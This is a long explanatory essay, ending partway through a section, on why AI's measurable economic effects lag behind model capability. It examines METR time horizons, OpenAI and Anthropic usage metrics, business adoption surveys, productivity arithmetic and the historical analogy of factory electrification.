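# Why AI's economic effects have lagged behind model capability: inertia, consumer habit and the missing product

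## Capability overhang: the gap between what models can do and how they are used

Capability overhang is the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and organisations do with them. The phrase became common in business and policy circles in January 2026, when OpenAI built a campaign around it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. AI models have improved very quickly since 2022, but the way firms and households operate seems to have changed much more slowly. Some writers attribute the delay to the spending and reorganisation that any new technology needs before it brings economic benefits. Others blame the inertia of large organisations, consumer habits, badly designed products, or models that still cannot do enough of a job to be worth the trouble. Knowing the size of the gap would help in choosing among these explanations, but existing measures of it are weaker than the confident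 use of the phrase suggests.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. For example, an agent handling an insurance claim can open the file, look up the policy and draft the decision, whereas a chatbot asked about the claim will explain how to assess it.

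### From capability to output

AI models need at least five things to make an economy richer. The first is capability, which is what a model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The second is access, which means that people can reach the model and have the licence, permission and data they need to use it. The third is adoption, which is whether a person or firm uses AI at all in a given period. The fourth is depth of use, which is how often an adopter uses AI and for how demanding a range of tasks. The fifth is changed output, which means more work, better work or the same work at lower cost.

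A hypothetical insurance office that settles water damage claims shows how capability, access, adoption and depth of use differ. In a test, a frontier model reads the claim form, the plumber's invoice and the policy, and drafts a correct decision, so the capability exists. The office gains access when the insurer buys licences and its security department allows customers' files into the system. If the insurer buys the licences but forbids the files, the access is of little use. Adoption follows once some of the claims handlers open the program. A survey might count the whole firm as an AI user because a few people tried it once that month, perhaps to soften the wording of refusal letters. Use would be deeper if an agent compared the photographs with the invoice, found the exclusion clause and prepared the file for a handler to check.

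Even then, output may not rise. Suppose every payout above a certain sum needs a supervisor's signature, and the supervisor can get through forty files a day. Faster drafting then only lengthens the supervisor's queue, and customers wait as long as before. The handlers would truthfully report that AI saves them hours, but the only change in the insurer's accounts would be the cost of the licences.

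Most arguments about AI's slow effects involve figures from different stages between model capability and economic output. The share of firms that use AI measures adoption, and it can be high even when those firms use AI only lightly. Time saved on a letter is closer to a measure of output, but saving that time doesn't mean an insurance claim has been settled.

### How fast capability has grown

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its unit is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An agent then attempts each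 task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. The horizon therefore measures difficulty rather than how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

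*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR built the harder tasks because models were outgrowing the old ones, and by May 2026 it was warning that measurements above 16 hours on those were unreliable. Progress has sped up. In a January update to its task set, METR (2026) put the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 at 196 days, or roughly seven months. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with a little over three for doubling every seven months.

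METR's trend seems more reliable than the individual time horizons behind it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis using more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings contained a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people. The doubling time could also change if METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

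Doublings in time horizon may also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes the earlier part of the famous time-horizon chart somewhat less impressive. The recent part is less affected, since models passed the easy stretch some time ago.

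The larger reservation is that most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people whose times set the scale start each task without prior context. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, which may be much less than an experienced employee would get done. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its usefulness to an employer depends heavily on knowing beforehand which tasks it can do reliably.

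Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use, which means reading a screen and clicking through it, than for software. Visual computer use is a large part of a claims handler's job. Models have improved since the note, so the ratio may be out of date.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such tasks. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Anthropic's Opus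 5.5 "borderline above the bar", where a year earlier such work was "clearly below the bar". OpenAI also finds that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set.

By one respectable measure, AI capability on well-specified technical tasks has grown about tenfold a year. It would be a mistake to assume that the 27-hour figure also applies to work in a claims office.

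### What OpenAI means by the overhang

OpenAI defined "capability overhang" in three different ways within four days. On 18 January 2026, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) described it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), the report that supplied the numbers, defined it as the gap between what the tools can do and "how typical users are using them", which covers depth of use but not value. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs the company's programme for governments, launched the report the same day with a blog post, *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026). The post placed the overhang between "those who are taking advantage of these tools and everybody else", which compares one group of users with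 another and leaves out capability.

The blog post's loose wording matters because the measurements follow Osborne's version, while the argument depends on one of the other two.

"Overhang" also has an older meaning in AI safety, where it refers to spare computing power. Chips may accumulate faster than knowledge of how to get intelligence out of them. If somebody then finds a much better method, they could run it at scale immediately, and capability could jump instead of climbing gradually, leaving people too little time to prepare. OpenAI uses the word for an independent claim, that customers aren't using abilities models already have, and the worry there is that the benefits will arrive late.

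OpenAI argues that customers need help to catch up. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said after Davos that wider deployment depends on returns, clean data and simpler systems. She called this "a change-management challenge, not a belief gap" (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar*). The technology analyst Benedict Evans counters that the overhang is a lack of product-market fit, meaning that the products do not yet meet a need well enough for users to return without prompting.

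### OpenAI's figures

The January report measures how much reasoning the model does for each user. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A reasoning model generates tokens as it works towards an answer, and harder questions generally take more of them. OpenAI counted these reasoning tokens, which it calls "thinking capabilities", for each monthly active subscriber to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Limiting the comparison to one plan was sensible because everyone in it had paid for the same models and tools.

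A subscriber at the 95th percentile used 7 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, and almost 3 times as many per message. The rest of the difference presumably comes from heavy users sending more messages, over twice as many, although ratios between percentiles do not multiply exactly. OpenAI's own employees averaged 15 times the median subscriber's total and more than 5 times as much per message. OpenAI considers this comparison conservative because it leaves out employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. But it compares an average with a median, and a few very heavy users can raise an average considerably. The employees also build AI for a living and pay no subscription.

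Among paying users of ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for large organisations) who had been active in the month, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. OpenAI presents this as a sign of untapped potential, and cites it alongside GDPval, a test in which frontier models did about 70% of a set of professional tasks as well as industry experts. But at least 81% of these users had tried each tool, and the figures do not measure how often they used it. An analyst who runs every spreadsheet through ChatGPT counts the same as one who has uploaded a single file.

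By August, OpenAI was comparing firms instead of people. *From assistance to execution* (2026) ranks OpenAI's enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user, and calls the top 10% "frontier firms" and those between the 45th and 55th percentiles "typical firms". Frontier firms in this sense are heavy users of AI and need not develop any themselves. In June they produced 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

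Part of this more than threefold rise in five months may come from a change in which products people were using. Agents produce far more text than chatbots because they work through long tasks and create files. By June, Codex accounted for 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together. A firm that moved its programmers from chat to agents would climb sharply in the ranking even if the value of their work rose only a little. OpenAI acknowledges that the Codex share reflects the length of tasks as well as how often people use the product. Other evidence in the report does suggest that some firms use AI more deeply than others. At frontier firms, 19% of weekly users work with "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents, compared with 3% at typical firms. Similarly, 21% use plug-ins that connect an agent to company data and tools, compared with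 9% at typical firms.

The January figure of 7 and the August figure of 8.3 do not form a single series, because they count different tokens and use different cut-off points, and one compares individuals while the other compares companies.

### What the ratios leave out

These ratios compare heavy users with typical ones, using heavy users as a stand-in for what the models could do if everyone made full use of them. They don't measure capability itself, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the proxy is imperfect for this reason. If every firm doubled its use of AI, the real overhang would shrink but the ratio would stay at 8.3. The ratio would also be unchanged right after OpenAI released a far better model, even though the overhang would have grown. If the heaviest users lost interest and used AI less, the ratio would fall, and the overhang would appear to have narrowed. A rising ratio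 also doesn't show whether the typical firm is using AI more or less than before.

Some spread between users is also normal for any tool that people need to different degrees. Someone who pays $20 a month to plan meals and tidy up emails may be getting everything they want from it. In the data, that person looks the same as an accountant who could hand half of the month-end close to AI but has never thought to try.

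Tokens are also an input, so counting them doesn't measure what users gain. Token use tends to rise when people do more useful work, but it also rises when a muddled request takes six attempts instead of one, and a more efficient model might give the same answer with half as many tokens. To connect tokens with benefits, OpenAI relies on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 enterprises, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. That is a correlation in self-reported data, and people whose work suits AI would probably use more features and save more time even if the features themselves made little difference. The August report adds customer stories, such as one about engineers at Virgin Atlantic who rework old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks. If that is accurate, it is a dramatic saving on one task, but it doesn't show how much the airline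 as a whole benefited.

Selection can easily distort comparisons between countries. Across more than 70 countries, the leading ones used 3 times as many reasoning tokens per Plus subscriber as the laggards, and the highest averages were in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam. OpenAI's note on method offers an explanation for at least some of this pattern. Twenty dollars is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people there who pay for Plus are likely to be unusually keen users.

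OpenAI also sells products meant to close the overhang. Osborne's post goes straight from the size of the overhang to the programmes that OpenAI offers governments, and the company charges many business customers by the token, so it benefits from a measure that treats higher token use as less overhang. Only OpenAI could have produced the counts, and it set out its definitions clearly enough for others to criticise. Its commercial interest is no reason to think the counts are false, but it is a reason to be careful about concluding that other customers should use much more because some already do.

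### Anthropic's comparison

*Labor market impacts of AI*, published in March 2026 by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, comes closer to measuring the gap itself. For each of the tasks that make up about 800 American occupations, the study examined whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, could speed the task up considerably, and whether the task appeared in people's work with Claude.

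For the first question, Anthropic used ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. For the second, a feasible task counts as covered once enough work-related use of it appears in Claude's traffic. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. Anthropic then averages these values across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the working time each task takes, and calls the result observed exposure.

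In computing and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Observed exposure was highest for computer programmers, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had none that could be measured.

This comparison suits the question because it sets possible uses against actual ones, but the gap can't be measured by simply subtracting one number from the other. Anthropic has data only on its own customers, so a task that everyone does with ChatGPT may count as unused. Giving half weight to work done alongside Claude lowers observed exposure further. The method also raises observed exposure by counting a task as covered once it is common enough in overall traffic, even if most firms have never tried it. Our imaginary claims office could never use its licences, and "draft a decision letter" would still count as covered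 because other insurers use Claude for it.

The theoretical ratings reflect language models from early 2023, before agents were of much practical use, so they probably miss tasks that models can do now. They also estimate capability rather than measure it, because they are judgements about what should be possible and nobody tested a model on each task.

Eloundou and colleagues gave the top score to authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies. Anthropic agrees that a language model could in theory speed this up, but has never observed Claude doing it. The reasons it gives for why a feasible task can be missing from the data include legal constraints, the need for particular software or a human check, and the limitations of the models. Refills add the same amount to the gap whichever of these is the cause.

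## Whether the economic effect is late, and by how much

Whether AI's economic effect is late depends on when it was due, and people who call it late have different dates in mind. The effect is well behind what some AI companies and investors forecast, but it has not been slower than the effects of earlier technologies. It is also close to what simple arithmetic predicts from present use, since American workers used generative AI in only about 6% of their working hours in mid-2026. If that arithmetic is roughly right, low use largely explains the productivity statistics, and the question is why people use such capable models so little.

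### Late by whose forecast

The boldest company forecasts are about capability and give no date for economic results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years. The term is defined as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review treats capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate stages, so these leaders could be right about capability years before the economy changed much.

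AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and full deployment. In a large survey that the RAND review cites, their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to deploy the machines. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

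Some forecasters predict that AI will double economic growth, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, which puts average US productivity growth since 1947 at about 2% a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That is close to the average, so any forecast that growth would have doubled by now was wrong.

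Investors may be similarly disappointed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that share prices are based on returns arriving sooner than most companies can produce them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Top economist says AI just hasn't delivered on the productivity hype*). He thinks the gains may well come, but perhaps after a "painful repricing" of the market.

Ordinary businesses have been better at forecasting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper in which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared the share of firms expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025 the forecasts were about right, and in the latest data adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted. By this measure adoption is slightly early,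 although firms were predicting only whether they would use AI, not what they would gain from it.

Comparison with earlier technologies allows the longest delay before AI's economic effect counts as late. American power stations began selling electricity in 1882, and the surge in factory productivity that economists usually credit to electric motors came in the 1920s. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years ago. A shorter wait would be reasonable for AI, because users can reach it through a phone or laptop they already own, whereas factory owners had to install motors and wiring. The comparison also draws on technologies that eventually raised productivity, and a technology that was never going to do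 so would look much the same in its fourth year.

### Why adoption surveys disagree

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Firm Data on AI* that published estimates of business adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Most of the disagreement comes from whom each survey counts, how it words the question and what period it covers.

The most quoted American figure for business use of AI comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), an account of Goldman Sachs research, reports that 25.0% of establishments used AI in the latest reading. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is now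 above 60%.

The Census headline figure gives a two-person plumbing firm the same weight as a national bank, and small firms are far more numerous. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that around the turn of the year 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting explains only part of the difference between surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in a survey of senior business leaders from about the same time, firms that used AI accounted for 78% of the labour force.

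The consultancy McKinsey found a still higher figure in its 2026 survey, with nearly nine in ten respondents saying that their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). The payments company Ramp instead measures whether businesses in its data paid for an AI product during the month, and 55.9% did in September 2026. Ramp's measure doesn't depend on respondents' memory, but it misses free tools, and firms that use Ramp may be keener on new software than most.

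Small changes in a survey's wording can also greatly affect measured adoption. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". A claims office that used AI to draft letters might well have answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, plotted the results by firm size. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did by February 2026. Some of that increase was real, but probably not most of it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* defends the change because the old question missed accounting, hiring and other back-office work. A Census economist had opposed it because results from before and after the change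 would not be comparable. Both arguments have merit.

The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. It explains in the questionnaire that this is the new name for AI. The latest 25.0% presumably includes answers to the reworded question, and it is too early to know whether some respondents now say no because they don't think the chatbot they use counts as superintelligence.

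The results of worker surveys also depend on the period they ask about. A national tracker found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, as Nordqvist reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (2026). In the same tracker, only 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. A Census household survey in March asked about 11 particular tasks and found that about 55% used AI, as Route Fifty reported in *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). People probably remember more uses when they see a list.

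Comparing results from the same survey over time is safer. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, as Kemp reported in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Daily use grew fastest in proportion, which suggests that some people who try AI come to rely on it. Most employees still don't use it in a normal week. Among those whose organisations had introduced AI, only 14% strongly agreed in May that it had transformed how work gets done.

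### Profits, productivity and pay

McKinsey's August 2026 report, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. An effect of any size counted, and respondents relied on their own judgement. Even by that low threshold, more than half of the organisations that use AI regularly apparently could not detect any effect on their profits.

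Published company accounts are consistent with this. Slok compared profit margins in the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. Margins rose from around 15% to 25% among the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, and stayed at about 10% among the other companies in the S&P 500. The comparison is an imperfect test of whether AI works. The Magnificent Seven include Nvidia, which makes the chips, and cloud companies that rent them out, so part of the rise in their margins came from selling AI to others. Margins at the other companies could also stay flat if AI cut every firm's costs and competition forced them to pass the savings on to customers. But then prices should fall or output per hour should rise, and neither has noticeably happened.

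The case of Ricoh, a digital services company, shows that a large improvement in one department can take a long time to show up in profits. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school studied the case, which Rogelberg recounts. Ricoh handed low-level administrative work on insurance claims to AI. It paid outside consultants about $500,000 and then about $200,000 a month in AI fees, and at first the work cost three times as much as when employees did it by hand. The division's productivity eventually tripled, but its headcount fell only from 44 to 39.

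Yotzov and colleagues have the broadest evidence from inside firms. With the help of central banks, they surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of the firms used AI. Yet 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

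Sales per employee can miss small gains from AI. If AI saves a firm's staff 2% of their time and they spend it checking their work more carefully, sales don't change. Even if the firm sold 1% more, a finance chief would struggle to distinguish that from the effect of a good quarter or a price rise. The survey is therefore strong evidence against large effects at most firms, but weak evidence against small ones. The same executives expected AI to have modest effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% (2.25% in the United States) and cutting employment by 0.7%.

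Official records don't depend on respondents' guesses or their enthusiasm for a tool. According to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) used Danish administrative data and found that adopting chatbots had only small effects on workers' earnings and hours. But such records can't show whether someone did more work in the same hours for the same pay, so they could miss a gain to the employer. The study also has little bearing on agents, because it covered chatbots and appeared in 2025.

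American employment data also show little effect. In a Census supplement from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). About four in five firms weren't using AI at all, so most of those reporting no change could hardly have answered differently.

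### What the arithmetic predicts

The best-known attempt to work out what AI ought to do for the economy is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that, for small changes,

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If drafting documents accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 20% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 1%.

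Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks within ten years. Ratings by Eloundou and colleagues implied that AI could help with about 20% of tasks, and he assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of those. He also assumed that it would cut labour costs on the affected tasks by 27%, the average reduction in early experiments with language models. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving came to 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

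He considered even this an upper limit, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn and later tasks would be harder. In an earlier version of the paper, that adjustment lowered the estimate from 0.71% to 0.55%, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). His estimate for GDP was higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

Survey data on reported use can now replace his forecasts. In the second quarter of 2026, US workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their working hours. They also estimated how much longer the same work would have taken without it. The average saving, counting non-users as zero, was 2.17% of total hours, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

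For every 100 hours worked, about 6.3 involved AI, and that work would have taken roughly 8.5 hours without it. Total hours would then have been 102.2, so AI affected 8.3% of the work. It saved 2.2 of the 8.5 hours, or 26%. With labour at the same share of costs as in Acemoglu's calculation, the gain is about 1.1%.

Acemoglu's figure for the share of work affected is therefore out of date. AI already affects nearly twice as much work as he expected it to affect profitably by 2034. Workers report a 26% saving on each task, almost the same as the 27% he assumed. This is surprising given how much models have improved, and it may mean that people mostly still give AI the same kinds of tasks as in 2023. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites an October 2026 interview in which Acemoglu acknowledged that agents had arrived faster than he anticipated but maintained that adoption in production was still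 slow.

The 1.1% gain depends on workers turning all the time they save into output of equal value. If they wasted a little over 40% of it, the gain would fall to Acemoglu's 0.66%. Some waste is likely, because in a Boston Consulting Group survey of about 12,000 frontline employees, which Rogelberg also describes, half of those who saved a full working day each week said they weren't using the time for more strategic work. The calculation also leaves out what employers pay for the tools.

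Another bias runs in the opposite direction, because better-paid workers save more time and an hour of their work adds more to GDP. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed about 20,000 American workers and found that the 9% who save at least eight hours a week account for more than half of the hours saved. Their online sample was not random, but the pattern fits the token counts, in which a few people use AI far more than everyone else.

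*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) put much larger savings into the formula and arrived at a gain of about 20% over ten years. It based those savings on experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and on projected improvements in the models. The result is inflated in two ways. First, reaching 20% requires AI to be used for every task it could help with, about a fifth of the economy's tasks, including those where it wouldn't be worth the cost. Second, the calculation treats a 175% increase in productivity as a 175% cost saving, which is impossible because a task can't save more than its full cost. A worker who becomes 175% more productive finishes in 36% of the time, a saving of 64%. Correcting this second error alone lowers the gain to about 7%.

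| | Share of work affected | Labour saving on that work | Labour's share of cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.66% |
| Reported use, spring 2026 | 8.3% | 26% | 0.53 | 1.1% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, over ten years | 20% | 175% | 0.57 | 20% |
| The same, with a possible saving | 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 7% |

Even 7% would be a large gain for an economy whose productivity normally grows by 2% a year. To reach it, people would have to use AI for more than twice as much of their work as they do now, and save more than twice as much time on it.

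The change in time savings over the past year matters more than the total for deciding whether the effect is late. Reported savings rose from 1.81% of hours in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.17% a year later. After the adjustment for labour's share of costs, that increase is equivalent to about 0.2 percentage points of growth. Output per hour grew by 2.1%, so AI use might account for a tenth of that growth. Productivity growth varies by more than this from year to year for other reasons, so nobody could identify a contribution of this size in the official series. To double productivity growth through time savings alone, the share of hours saved would have to rise by nearly 4 percentage points every year, about ten times as fast as it did.

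Time savings rose by a fifth over a period in which METR's time horizons grew several-fold. Wider adoption at the current intensity of use would add little. People who used generative AI for work in a given week used it in about 16% of their working hours. If every worker used it that much and saved time at the same rate, the result would be a one-time gain of about 3%. That is probably too high, because people who don't use AI tend to have jobs that suit it less.

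The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, which is a serious limitation. *contra acemoglu on ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this excludes the most important channels, above all research. If AI made more fields of science depend on computing power, the post argues, productivity growth could double. The objection is a good reason to distrust 0.66% as a forecast for the whole decade, and to distrust the formula as a guide to what AI might eventually do. But the formula is still a fair guide to what should be visible in 2026, since a discovery made this year has to become a product before it raises anybody's output.

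### The building boom

Building the infrastructure for AI has already had a large economic effect. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI hardware investment in the US national accounts is $697 billion (2.1% of GDP) above its 2022 level, as Lichtenberg reports. Construction employment connected with data centres has risen by 319,000 more than the general trend in construction would imply. The bank also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies publicly attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that aren't refilled when someone leaves, so subtracting it from the construction gain doesn't give AI's net effect on employment.

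GDP includes a data centre when a company builds it, even if no one ever uses it for anything worthwhile. The $697 billion overstates the contribution to American output, because part of the money buys imported equipment, which GDP excludes. The construction jobs end when the building is finished.

The same caution applies to revenue. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. That revenue reflects how much AI capacity other companies are installing. Business spending on the use of models is better evidence of economic benefit, because a firm that keeps paying presumably expects to gain more than it spends. But that spending is still a cost to the buyer, and some of it brings very little benefit. At companies such as Meta, internal leaderboards rewarded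 employees for using more tokens, and according to Rogelberg some workers ran AI just for the sake of it.

Strong GDP growth during a construction boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made work more productive, since the construction could raise GDP without any such gain. If investors lost patience and building stopped, growth would weaken even if offices were getting more out of AI than ever.

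### What GDP leaves out

Some economists suspect that AI has already produced benefits that the statistics don't capture. GDP values goods and services mostly at the prices people pay, so a free chatbot that helps someone understand a diagnosis or a tenancy agreement adds almost nothing to it. If a student replaces a paid tutor with the chatbot, GDP falls, although the student may be learning just as much. GDP can also leave out improvements in quality. If an insurer starts settling claims in two days instead of three weeks for the same premium, its customers get a better service, but its measured output may not change.

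The objection is right about what GDP measures, but whether it can explain the missing growth depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose 100 million Americans each got $50 a month of value from free AI tools. That would be $60 billion a year, or just under 0.2% of a GDP of about $33 trillion. To match a doubling of productivity growth, the unmeasured benefit would have to grow by about $660 billion, or $6,600 per user, every year. The benefit also has to be new. Free search engines, maps and encyclopaedias were missing from GDP long before 2022, and to the extent that people use a chatbot in place of a search engine, one unmeasured service has replaced another.

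If the unmeasured benefit were nevertheless large, AI would be making people better off more or less on schedule. National accounts would not capture the gain, so a government that wanted to measure it would need to ask households what payment they would accept to give it up. Wages, profits and tax receipts would be no higher, so the benefit could not repay the investors financing the data centres or pay for public services. It would also leave the evidence from firms largely unchanged, because executives who see no change in sales per employee are describing their own businesses, which a patient's free conversation with a chatbot at home does not affect. The statistics do omit much of what firms spend on training and redesigning work, but that spending is an investment whose returns have yet to arrive.

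## Complementary investment: why a useful technology pays off late

Complementary investment is the spending on training, data, software and redesigned work that a technology needs before it pays off. A firm can look less productive for a while as it makes this investment, even if the investment is sensible. If AI needs a lot of it, firms that make little use of AI in 2026 may still be building what would make heavier use worthwhile, rather than neglecting an opportunity. The best evidence for this explanation comes from electricity and computers, and there is much less evidence from AI itself.

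Complementary investment matters most for a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, which is useful in most industries and prompts further inventions in them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) adds that such a technology keeps improving, and argues that AI potentially qualifies. A faster printer saves time from the first day because it fits into an office's existing routine, but a general-purpose technology can change which routine is best. Somebody then has to work out the new routine and teach it to everyone while the old one keeps running.

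### How factories electrified

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made electricity the standard comparison in a 1990 paper about computers. An online guide to that paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, sums up his argument that in 1900 an observer could have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains what was happening on the factory floor.

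In a steam-powered factory, one central engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. For the next decade or so, owners mostly put a motor where the steam engine had been and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor worked as before.

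During the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. A department could then work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the building, and managers could more easily put related machines together. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

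The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space where the belts had been. Lighting improved, and workers could control the speed of each machine more precisely. Factories could also spread out over a single storey, because they no longer had to stack floors to keep the shafts short. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Those manufacturers had chosen to convert and were probably the ones with most to gain. Even so, a gain of that size was far larger than any possible saving on coal.

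Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long the gains took to reach the national statistics.

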